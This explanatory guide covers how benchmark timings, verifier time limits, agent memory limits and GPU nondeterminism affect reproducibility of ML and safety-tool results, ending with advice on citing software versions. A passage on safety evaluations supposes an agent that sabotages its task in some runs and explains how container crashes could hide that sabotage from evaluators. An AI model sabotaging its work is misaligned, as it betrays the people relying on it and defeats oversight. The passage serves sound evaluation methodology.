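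| Benchmark | Median change in running time | Faster in all 12 tests | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.20% | 91 of 102 (89%) | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 48 of 140 (34%) | 11 (8%) |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.04% | 470 of 498 (94%) | 411 (83%) |

SWE-Perf's result was poor because its gains were too small, although it also uses a cautious estimate that makes them look smaller. Noise doesn't explain the result, since SWE-Perf's measurements varied less than those of the other two benchmarks. In those two, the typical improvement halved the running time, and about nine in ten improvements reduced it every time.

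A rerun on the same GPU model should come close to the published ratio. A rerun on a different model should still show a speedup if the published one was large, but the ratio may differ.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

If a rerun measured LayerLog's speedup at 1.3 instead of 1.5, its developers could call the result close and a critic could call it a failure. They can avoid the argument by agreeing on a tolerance before anyone runs the test. ACM's rules don't supply one. The superseded version, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), asks for agreement within a tolerance "deemed acceptable for experiments of the given type", and D'Elia and colleagues say evaluators have to make a subjective decision.

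The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tested have more precise rules. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) requires the average time saved to exceed two standard deviations of the new program's times. The ten invented runs in the earlier example would pass this rule, since they saved 4.83 seconds on average and two standard deviations were 1.84 seconds.

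Both rules have weaknesses. SWE-fficiency's rule could pass a gain of 1% if the timings were very steady. GSO requires a minimum gain, but a single slow test is enough to fail an improvement. This may be why only 38% of its tasks passed on every machine, even though the typical gain was large.

A developer can state a range for the overall speedup and use the rerun's confidence interval to judge it. LayerLog's developers might write: "On one H100 SXM, with the listed versions and settings, LayerLog is 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as Transformers over ten rounds. On other NVIDIA data-centre GPUs it is faster, but we don't predict by how much." Possible reruns on an H100 SXM would then count as follows:

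| 95% interval in the rerun | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1.44 to 1.50 | Confirmed, because the whole interval is inside the range |
| 1.35 to 1.45 | Undecided, so run more rounds |
| 1.18 to 1.26 | Not confirmed, because the whole interval is outside the range |

The range extends roughly 10% either side of the measured speedup of 1.53 to allow for differences between two GPUs of the same model. The developers measured 1.49 on their own second machine. The range must not include 1, or a rerun that found no speedup could count as confirmation. A result far above the range needs investigating too, since something may have slowed the baseline.

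### A failed rerun of a vLLM improvement

The vLLM forum thread *Unexpected performance gap when reproducing PR #25337 benchmark results on A100 PCIe* is an example of a rerun without an agreed tolerance or matching conditions. The users who started it were working on how vLLM calculates positions for models that accept images as well as text. They wanted to confirm the gains reported in pull request 25337, a proposed change to vLLM's code that the project had since accepted. They named the exact commits before and after the change and posted their commands and full results.

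| | Pull request, before | Pull request, after | Rerun, before | Rerun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait for the first token (ms) | 229.5 | 203.8 | 1,176.1 | 1,193.5 |
| Mean time per later token (ms) | 40.7 | 36.3 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Requests finished per second | 9.82 | 9.84 | 5.91 | 5.92 |
| Number of prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

In the pull request, both latencies fell by about 11%. In the rerun, they rose by 1.5% and 0.5%.

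The rerun used the same code as the pull request, but much else differed. The pull request used Qwen3-VL-4B, which the users could not find on Hugging Face, so they ran the 8-bit version of a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. They used an A100 PCIe, and it is unclear from the thread which GPU produced the pull request's figures. The A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so vLLM would have had to calculate in another format. The prompts averaged 53 tokens in the rerun and 94 in the pull request, although both sets apparently came from the same collection.

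The load was different too, even though both tests sent ten requests per second. In the pull request's test, the server finished almost ten per second and kept up. In the rerun, it finished about six, and at one point 97 of the 100 requests were in progress. Much of the wait for the first token in the rerun was probably time in a queue.

The rerun could have missed a real gain. In the pull request, the change cut the time to first token by 26 milliseconds. The same saving would be only 2% of the rerun's 1,176 milliseconds, too little to detect by running 100 prompts once before the change and once after. The rerun's median wait rose by 8% while its mean rose by 1.5%, which also suggests a lot of noise. The pull request's figures appear to come from one run each as well, so its 11% gain has no confidence interval.

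Nobody in the thread found the cause. The only reply attributes the result to the model, the hardware and the number of prompts, and ends by telling readers to mention the @RunLLM bot for follow-ups. Those factors could explain why the rerun was slower overall, but the reply doesn't explain why the improvement disappeared, and nobody posted a further test.

The users could have narrowed down the cause by changing one condition at a time, starting with a lower request rate so that the server kept up. Even at the rerun's slow pace, 1,000 prompts would take under three minutes, so ten runs of each commit would take less than an hour, plus loading time. The thread neither confirms nor refutes the pull request. In ACM's terms, the rerun isn't a failed reproduction, because the operating conditions were different.

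### What conference badges certify

Many computer science conferences invite authors to submit their artifacts for checking, usually after accepting the paper. Papers whose artifacts pass carry badges on the first page.

| ACM badge | What it certifies | Does anyone rerun the timings? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifacts are in a public archive | No |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | They are documented and complete, and the scripts run | Not necessarily; the times don't have to match |
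| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts | Yes, if speed is a main result |
| Results Replicated | Other people obtained them without the authors' artifacts | Yes, if speed is a main result |

Conferences choose which badges to offer. MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, offered the first three in 2026. OSDI '26, a leading systems conference run by USENIX, offered only Artifacts Available, so no paper there earned a badge for a confirmed timing.

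According to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, evaluators for the Results Reproduced badge use the same or a comparable setup and check that their results are consistent with the paper's main claims. Most EuroSys evaluators are graduate students and early-career researchers, and in 2025 they had about 20 days between submission and decision. They can use their own machines, a cloud service or, if an artifact can't run elsewhere, the authors' machines. A rerun on the authors' machine can catch a careless measurement but can't show whether a speedup depends on that machine.

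*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that evaluators check whether code can produce results, not whether it produced the numbers in the paper. This is fair for the Functional badge but less so for Results Reproduced, where evaluators do compare results. Even then, they could accept a speedup of 6 as support for a paper that reported 8.

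The database conference SIGMOD tried this kind of check in 2008. In *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008*, Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues report that 54 of the 78 accepted papers took part and that the committee at least partly repeated the results of 44. (The counts in their chart add up to 53 and 43.) Their "repeatability" is closer to ACM's current "reproducibility", since other people ran the authors' code.

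The committee could not repeat any results from 11 papers, including one that SIGMOD had rejected. Three needed hardware the committee didn't have, two needed unavailable software, one had code that would not install, and five had code that failed while running. None of the 11 failed because the committee's timings differed from the published ones. In one case the authors had sent the wrong version of their code, and the committee later repeated all of that paper's results.

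Recent figures from systems conferences look similar. The sysartifacts website lists 46 artifact submissions for USENIX ATC 2025, from 46% of accepted papers. Of these, 45 earned the Available badge, 43 Functional and 35 Results Reproduced. SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys* gives totals of 161, 136 and 75 for the same badges from 2021 to 2025. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so the EuroSys artifacts without a Results Reproduced badge did not necessarily fail that evaluation.

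Authors who volunteer to have their code checked have usually prepared it, so these rates are probably higher than for papers in general. Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 AI papers from four security conferences, whether or not the authors had asked for a check. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), they spent more than eight person-years, got 46% of the available artifacts to run, and reproduced the published results from only 20% of the code repositories they tested. The study was not specifically about timings, but a program has to run before anyone can check its timing.

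### Continuous benchmarks and tests shipped with a tool

InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how fast serving engines such as vLLM run on different chips. It repeats a test whenever the configuration changes, whereas a conference checks a paper once. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every point on the benchmark's charts links to a public record of the run that produced it. The script for each test specifies the container image, command line and division of work between GPUs, so anyone with the same hardware can run the test again.

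InferenceX also has rules against unrepresentative runs. In its test of long coding sessions, a valid run lasts at least 15 minutes, so the 17-second rerun of the vLLM pull request would have been far too short. The server also has to generate the full requested length of every answer. The software marks runs that break the rules as invalid.

GitHub, which hosts the runs, deletes the logs and raw measurements after 90 days, though the results remain in SemiAnalysis's database. SemiAnalysis used to run the tests every night but stopped when there were too many combinations. Nightly runs of an unchanged configuration would show how much its results vary by chance. If a test runs only once after each change, readers can't tell a small improvement from noise.

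InferenceX covers serving engines, not safety tools. vLLM-Lens gets most of its speed from vLLM, so its users could still use InferenceX to see whether a new version of vLLM is faster. InferenceX would not show whether saving activations had become slower.

Developers can fill that gap by including a benchmark with their tool. vLLM has one, and because the forum users ran it with a similar command, readers can compare their results line by line with those in the pull request. Readers can see the difference in load only because both sources include the whole table.

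NVIDIA's *Qwen3-VL Embedding Cache A/B* is a benchmark recipe that runs the same model the forum users ran, once with a cache for processed images and once without, and changes no other setting. NVIDIA reports 16.4% more output throughput with the cache and a 27.7% shorter average wait for the first token. A user who follows the recipe and gets a different gain can rule out the model and workload as causes and look first at the GPU or software version.

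Shipped tests are weak evidence of what a user will gain because the developer chooses the workload. NVIDIA's recipe sends 1,000 requests that draw on only 200 images, so 80% of them reuse an image that the model has already processed. Someone whose images are all different would gain nothing from the cache. Users should run the test as supplied to check the claim, then rerun it with their own inputs to see what they would gain.

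### Timings of tools that change every week

Developers can object that confirming a timing is wasted effort when the tool will have changed within weeks. A pending change to NNsight, for example, removed most of its published disadvantage against vLLM-Lens. SemiAnalysis also says that static benchmarks "quickly become obsolete". A conference committee may take months to confirm a timing, and by then users may have moved to a newer version.

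The objection is a good reason not to spend weeks confirming an old figure, but published timings still need to be checkable. A timing published with version numbers remains accurate for those versions, but it becomes misleading when the developer leaves "10 times faster" on the project's front page after the competing library has improved. Someone choosing a library needs a new measurement, and the easiest way to get one is to run the old script with the new releases.

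Developers can also help by explaining where a speedup comes from. The vLLM-Lens developers traced most of NNsight's slowness to specific problems in one release, so readers know that the 10.6 figure may not hold once NNsight's developers fix them. A speedup that comes from saving less data will last until the competing tool offers the same option. A large speedup won't necessarily last longer than a small one, since a single fault can produce a very large ratio.

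Rerunning a benchmark need not take long. LayerLog's full test takes about half an hour, so running it for a combined 20 releases of LayerLog and Transformers a year would take about ten hours of GPU time. LayerLog's developers could run three rounds for most releases, and all ten only if the result fell outside the stated range. If that is too much, they can write "1.5 times as fast as Transformers 5.6.0, November 2026", so readers know how old the figure is and what to install to check it.

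## When hardware and time limits change a safety result

Slow hardware or a tight limit on time or memory can change the findings of some safety tools. A verifier that runs out of time leaves the property unproven, and an agent that runs out of memory may fail a task it could have completed. Even a change of GPU can make a language model answer the same question differently. By contrast, the slower of two interpretability libraries should produce the same activations and only take longer.

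### Time limits for verifiers

Proving that no small change to an input alters a network's answer can take days, so users give the verifier a time limit. A timeout leaves the question open and isn't evidence of a flaw. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that some runs timed out even on problems constructed so that the property provably holds.

At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented Amazon machines. Each team chose one of three types, which cost about the same:

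| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Main memory | GPU | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None | 3 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

The three verifiers without a GPU finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. Hardware may not be the main reason, since one of them is a deliberately simple baseline.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and these limits should total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues, however, list two benchmarks that total 11.5 and 15 hours. Speed within the limit no longer affects the score, but under the rules in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the fastest verifier on each solved problem earned two extra points. In 2026 a correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150, so timing out was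 far better for a verifier's score than guessing.

The organisers also measured how long each verifier takes to start, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjusted the time limits to compensate. One benchmark allows only 20 seconds per problem, so without the adjustment the slowest verifier to start would have spent more than half of that time starting up.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but some networks are much harder for it. To prepare one of the benchmarks, its proposer gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, based on six image classifiers, and 2,994 timed out. These are the results for two of the classifiers, which had the same training images and faced input changes of the same size:

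| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified accuracy if every timeout became a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no small change to the image alters the label. CNN-7 leads by almost six points, but if the verifier had unlimited time, the wider network could turn out to be more robust.

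### The same verifier on a slower machine

In this invented example, a verifier has 100 seconds for each of 100 problems, and machine B takes twice as long as machine A.

| Time needed on A | Time needed on B | Problems | Solved on A | Solved on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | Up to 20 s | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 10 to 50 s | 20 to 100 s | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 50 to 100 s | 100 to 200 s | 9 | 9 | 0 |
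| Over 100 s | Over 200 s | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 84 | 75 |

Someone who tests only on machine B will report nine fewer proofs, even though the verifier and the networks are identical. The ranking of verifiers can change too. A second verifier that solves 80 of the problems, each within 40 seconds on machine A, would rank behind the first on that machine (80 proofs to 84) but ahead of it on machine B (80 to 75).

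The number of answers lost on a slower machine depends on how many arrive close to the time limit. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the correct answers were spread fairly evenly over a 900-second limit, so a slower machine would have missed many of them. Nearly all the incorrect answers came in the first few seconds, so it would still have returned those.

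Doubling the limit on machine B would restore all 84 proofs. Real machines don't slow every problem equally, so researchers may have to find a suitable limit by trial. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses limits of 900 seconds for most problems and 1,800 for the rest. The researchers tried several limits on their own machine and chose these because they let the verifiers match their good VNN-COMP scores. This method is fair to the rival verifiers, but it requires published scores to match. Publishing the time for every problem is a more general solution, because readers can then work out how many proofs any shorter limit would have allowed.

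Hardware can still affect a safety result when timeouts are left out of the statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that uses α,β-CROWN to find the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. Its robustness statistics exclude the cases that timed out, which were 1% to 1.6% for three datasets and 5% for the fourth. The fourth was the only one that the researchers ran without a GPU. The network for that dataset may be harder to verify, but slower hardware could also have caused more of the difficult cases to time out and be excluded.

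Longer time limits aren't always worth the extra computing time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared methods of training networks to be easier to verify. On one image dataset, cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left their comparison unchanged and reduced verification time for one method from 1,311 hours to 208. On a harder dataset, they needed a limit of 250 seconds. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the limit to get a few more proofs.

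### Memory limits for AI agents

Tests of AI agents often run each task in a container, which limits how much memory the agent can use. The best measurements of how this affects scores come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026. Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose developers recommend CPU and memory amounts for each task. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors.

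The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and shuts the container down if its memory use reaches a separate kill threshold. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The service behind the official leaderboard lets containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, and kept the Claude model, the tasks and the software around the model the same.

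| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

With up to three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes. The score barely moved because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With no resource limit, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that gain, so the rest must have come from agents doing things they couldn't do before.

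In one task, for example, some models start by installing many Python data analysis packages. With a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore changes what the task tests. A tight limit favours economical agents, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools, and both are reasonable things to test.

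The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in existing software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. These tasks need fewer resources, so fewer runs come close to the limit.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers publish both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the task is killed. The gap between the two should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

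### What carries over to safety evaluations

Some safety evaluations test whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system. Like Terminal-Bench, these evaluations measure ability, so a tight memory limit can make an agent look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators should set generous limits to learn what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model, or copy a particular product's limits to learn what the agent could do in that product.

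Other evaluations test whether an agent misbehaves, for instance by sabotaging its task. A crash counts as a failure in a coding test, but here it may count as good behaviour because the agent never got the chance to misbehave. Suppose an agent would sabotage 50 of 1,000 runs, and 5.8% of runs crash at random before the agent acts. The evaluators would see about 47 cases of sabotage, which is a small error. But the crashes might not be random. If the sabotage involves a program that uses a lot of memory, the container could shut down in most of the runs where the agent attempts it. Evaluators should count crashed runs separately and repeat them with more memory.

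The 6-point effect doesn't carry over, since it depends on how much memory the tasks need. A test made up only of questions has no container to run out of memory, but it can fail in other ways. The research group Epoch AI tested several open models on a set of science questions through different commercial providers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and a few requests ran past a ten-minute limit. For that comparison, Epoch AI retried these requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. In a safety test, a badly written scoring program could count an empty answer as a refusal.

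Time limits also make an agent's score depend on the serving engine. In 15 minutes, an agent can write at most 45,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, but only 22,500 at 25. Switching to a faster engine may therefore make the same model appear more capable or more dangerous.

### Different answers at temperature 0

Temperature controls how randomly a program picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. But the answer can change with the batch size or the GPU, because these can change the order of additions, which affects rounding.

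*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. It adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

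Multiplying matrices involves thousands of such additions. The GPU's software groups them in whatever way is fastest for the chip and the batch size, so the order of additions for a prompt may change when it shares a batch with 31 others instead of running alone. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the matrix units in different generations of NVIDIA GPUs also round differently.

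These errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know". The two answers differed from that point on, because every later token depended on the text before it.

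Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, with two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For two of the models, these are the standard deviations of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points:

| Model | AIME'24, 16-bit | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
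| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, which give small errors more chances to change a token. Yuan and colleagues report "up to 9% variation" for it on AIME'24, but the standard deviation across the 12 configurations was 9.15 points, so the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which is much larger, the variation was about one point.

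Cooper and colleagues compared the text that models generated on three types of GPU. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, though different text can still lead to the same final answer. They also found differences unrelated to hardware, because one model's prompt template inserts the current date and tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This alone changed the text for up to 37.6% of problems, until they held the date constant.

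### Do refusals change too?

Changes in wording matter less to a safety evaluator than changes in whether the model refuses a harmful request. Kadadekar (2026) found in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* that changes in refusal are rare. In the first test, on three small models, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of the automatic verdicts on safety prompts and 0.14% of those on ordinary questions. A reviewer then read 63 of the changed answers and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal scored as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

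A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more often than other answers. The rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Of the changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards less safe answers, but the test was too small to show an overall effect.

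Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which makes the calculation for each request independent of the batch size. The verdict changed in 22 cases in normal mode and in none in batch-invariant mode. This is good evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the changes, at least for those small models on an H100.

An effect this small won't make a safe model dangerous, but it could reverse the ranking of two models that refuse 99.8% and 99.9% of harmful requests. A gap of that size means little unless both models were tested with the same batch size and GPU type.

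Verifiers can also disagree when a counterexample lies almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. Earlier VNN-COMP rules allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, so one verifier could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample slightly outside the limits, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly and recalculated the output with fixed software versions on a CPU. If the output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still received full points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to penalise another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in these cases still depends on the chosen software and machine.

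### The speed cost of repeatable output

Batch-invariant modes are the remedy with the least overhead. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication, reported by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. These modes remove the effect of batch size but not of GPU type.

Calculating in 32 bits instead of 16 nearly removes both effects, but Yuan and colleagues found that it doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, but the GPU still reads 32-bit weights for each multiplication.

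Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse fixes the order of additions and does the conversion inside the multiplication, which halves that traffic. The matrix multiplications they tested gave exactly the same results on all three GPU types. In their tests of whole models, only one problem across 12 combinations of model and benchmark still produced different text. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but these ratios don't show how much slower it is than ordinary 16-bit inference.

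The extra time is worthwhile for an auditor who needs to reproduce the exact text of one harmful answer. Someone estimating how often a model gives harmful answers would usually do better to use that time for more runs.

### Ordinary variation between runs

Agents' scores also vary when the configuration stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a published lead of 2 or 3 points from single runs could be due to chance.

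Scores still varied at temperature 0, where one model scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Numerical differences can change an early token, and the agent's tools may also respond differently or at different speeds. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then tried different solutions.

Averaging over more runs reduces this kind of variation. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two agents' average scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points with one run each and 0.7 with ten. But ten runs under a tight memory limit would only give a more precise score for that limit.

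An average can also hide how much a model's results vary between attempts. One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If the tasks were cyberattacks, the 52.9% would matter most to a safety evaluator, since an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Repeating a test on one machine can miss numerical differences. With the same GPU, software and batches, a model at temperature 0 may give ten identical answers, then a different one on another GPU. Evaluators can check for these differences by changing the batch size or GPU between repeats. They can also use a higher temperature and average many runs, as Yuan and colleagues recommend. On AIME'24, the variation between configurations for the DeepSeek model they tested was 1.7 points when they averaged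 16 runs and 0.4 with 64.

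## How to cite a particular version of a program

Before attributing a different result to the GPU, a researcher has to rule out a difference in software version. This is only possible if the original paper gives the version and the code for that version is still available where readers can find it. Rules for citing software cover both, and they also help developers get credit.

### The six FORCE11 principles

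*Software Citation Principles* (Smith, Katz and Niemeyer, 2016) sets out six principles from a working group at FORCE11, an organisation concerned with how researchers publish their work. The last column applies them to safety tools.

| Principle | What a citation should do | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Appear in the reference list, on the same basis as a paper or book | Thanking the developers of TransformerLens only in the acknowledgments |
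| Credit and attribution | Help to credit everyone who contributed | Crediting a 2026 release of vLLM only to the nine authors of a 2023 paper |
| Unique identification | Give an identifier that is unique worldwide and that machines can process | "We used Inspect", which is also the name of a standard Python module |
| Persistence | Use an identifier and description that outlast the software | Relying on a GitHub address |
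| Accessibility | Help readers to get the software and its documentation | A reference that leads only to a paper |
| Specificity | Identify the version used | "A recent vLLM" |

The principles cover how to cite software, not which software to cite. They also don't require the software to be free. For a commercial program, a product number or a page where readers can buy it is enough.

A GitHub link can meet three of the principles, since it can identify a program, lead to it and specify the version. But it can't guarantee persistence, because the developers can delete the repository. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend an identifier that opens a permanent page that describes the software and links to the code. If the code disappears, readers can at least see what the researchers used.

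Two guides updated this advice in 2026. *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (Broekgaarden, Van-Lane and colleagues, September 2026) describes seven steps for researchers, from listing the software they used to checking the finished references. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, October 2026) discusses the reasons and open questions at greater length. Both guides came from the same NASA-funded workshop and share many authors, so they aren't independent support for each other.

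The guides keep the 2016 principles and add another reason to name the version. A program's contributors change between releases, so the version cited also determines who gets credit. The guides differ slightly on what citation is for. Van-Lane and colleagues list reproducibility as one of its four functions, while Broekgaarden and colleagues treat it mainly as a way to give credit and say that it helps reproducibility "only in part". The second view is more realistic for timing claims, because a rerun needs all the information on the report form, and the version number is only one line of it.

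### Version numbers, hashes and DOIs

A version number such as 1.1.0 is easy to read, but it doesn't always refer to the same code. Most projects record their changes with a program called Git and usually mark a release with a tag, a label that points to one commit. Developers can move the tag to another commit.

Nobody can move a *commit hash* in this way, because Git calculates it from the contents of the commit, but a hash doesn't tell readers where to find the code. Smith and colleagues advise against citing just a repository address and a commit, since the project may switch to another version-control system, and its developers can overwrite the history or remove the repository. They accept this form as a fallback when the developers haven't registered a DOI or the researcher ran code from between two releases.

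A *DOI* (digital object identifier) is a name in a central registry that leads to a web page. If the page moves, the organisation that maintains the DOI can update the address. Van-Lane and colleagues report that over 90% of software DOIs come from Zenodo, a free archive supported by the European physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo keeps its own copy of a program's files, so they remain available even if the developers delete their GitHub account.

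Zenodo registers two DOIs for a first upload, one for that version and one, the concept DOI, for all versions together. Every later version gets its own DOI. Zenodo's help page *What is DOI versioning?* gives these examples for one program:

- Version 1.0: 10.5281/zenodo.60943
- Version 1.1: 10.5281/zenodo.800648
- All versions: 10.5281/zenodo.705645

You can't tell from the numbers which kind of DOI you have. According to OpenAIRE, a European open science organisation, the concept DOI opens the latest version's page. A paper that reports timings for version 1.0 but cites the concept DOI would therefore send readers to version 1.1. OpenAIRE recommends the version's own DOI for normal use, and the concept DOI for referring to the program in general.

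### The Software Heritage identifier

Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, devised the SWHID, an identifier that needs no registry. SWHID first stood for "Software Heritage Identifier" and now stands for "Software Hash Identifier". The SWHID became the international standard ISO/IEC 18670 on 23 April 2025, according to Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)*.

According to SWHID's *Core identifiers*, each identifier consists of the letters `swh`, the version of the scheme (1), the type of object and a hash, separated by colons. The object can be the contents of a file (`cnt`), a directory (`dir`), a commit (`rev`), a release (`rel`) or a snapshot of a whole repository (`snp`).

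The calculation starts with individual files. A file that contains only the word "hello" and a line break has the identifier `swh:1:cnt:ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a`, whoever calculates it. A directory's hash is calculated from the names and hashes of the files in it. A commit's hash is calculated from the hash of the project's top directory, the author, the date, the message and the preceding commit. Changing one character in any file therefore changes the commit's identifier.

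Anyone with a copy of the code can recalculate the hash in its SWHID and check that it matches the citation. A DOI alone doesn't allow this check, although Zenodo's pages list a checksum for each file. But the SWHID standard doesn't cover how to find a copy, according to its summary (ISO, 2025). If no archive has one, a SWHID may identify code that nobody can get.

| Identifier | If the repository moves | If the developers delete their account | If they rewrite the history |
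|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Readers have to find the new address | Still useful if a package index has the release | The tag may point to different code |
| Commit hash | Still works if the Git history moved too | Still identifies the code, but readers need another copy | The commit may disappear from the repository |
| DOI for one release | Still works | Still works | Still works |
| DOI for all releases | Still works, but opens the latest version | Same | Same |
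| SWHID | Still works if an archive has a copy | Same | Same |

The DOI rows apply when the archive holds the code itself. If the developers rewrite the history only to change old commit messages, the `rev` SWHIDs change but the `dir` SWHIDs stay the same, because the files haven't changed.

Van-Lane and colleagues recommend DOIs over SWHIDs because journals can already handle DOIs and registration agencies count citations to them. They think SWHIDs would be good identifiers if software were the only thing people cited, but doubt that publishers want a second system. Researchers can include both when both exist, since the DOI helps the developers get credit and the SWHID lets readers check the code.

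### Links to "main" and "latest"

A link to a repository's main branch doesn't identify a particular version of the code, because the branch moves forward with each new commit and readers see whatever is newest when they click. For a project as busy as vLLM, that could be any of hundreds of commits within a few months. A download named "latest" has the same problem, because the developers replace the file and keep the name.

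An access date helps a little, because the reader can look for the last commit before that date. But a busy project may have dozens of commits from that day, and the researcher may have installed the program weeks earlier.

Citation tools can also cite the wrong version of a program. Software Heritage's *Citation workflow and architecture* describes a service that produces a citation from the details stored with the code. If the user enters a repository's address, the service reads those details from the latest version of the main branch. If the user enters the SWHID of a commit or release, it reads them from that commit or release.

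### What goes into a CITATION.cff file

Developers can tell people how to cite a program by putting a file called CITATION.cff in the top directory of its repository. Here is one for LayerLog, the invented plug-in from the report form:

```
cff-version: 1.2.0
message: Please cite the release of LayerLog that you ran.
title: LayerLog
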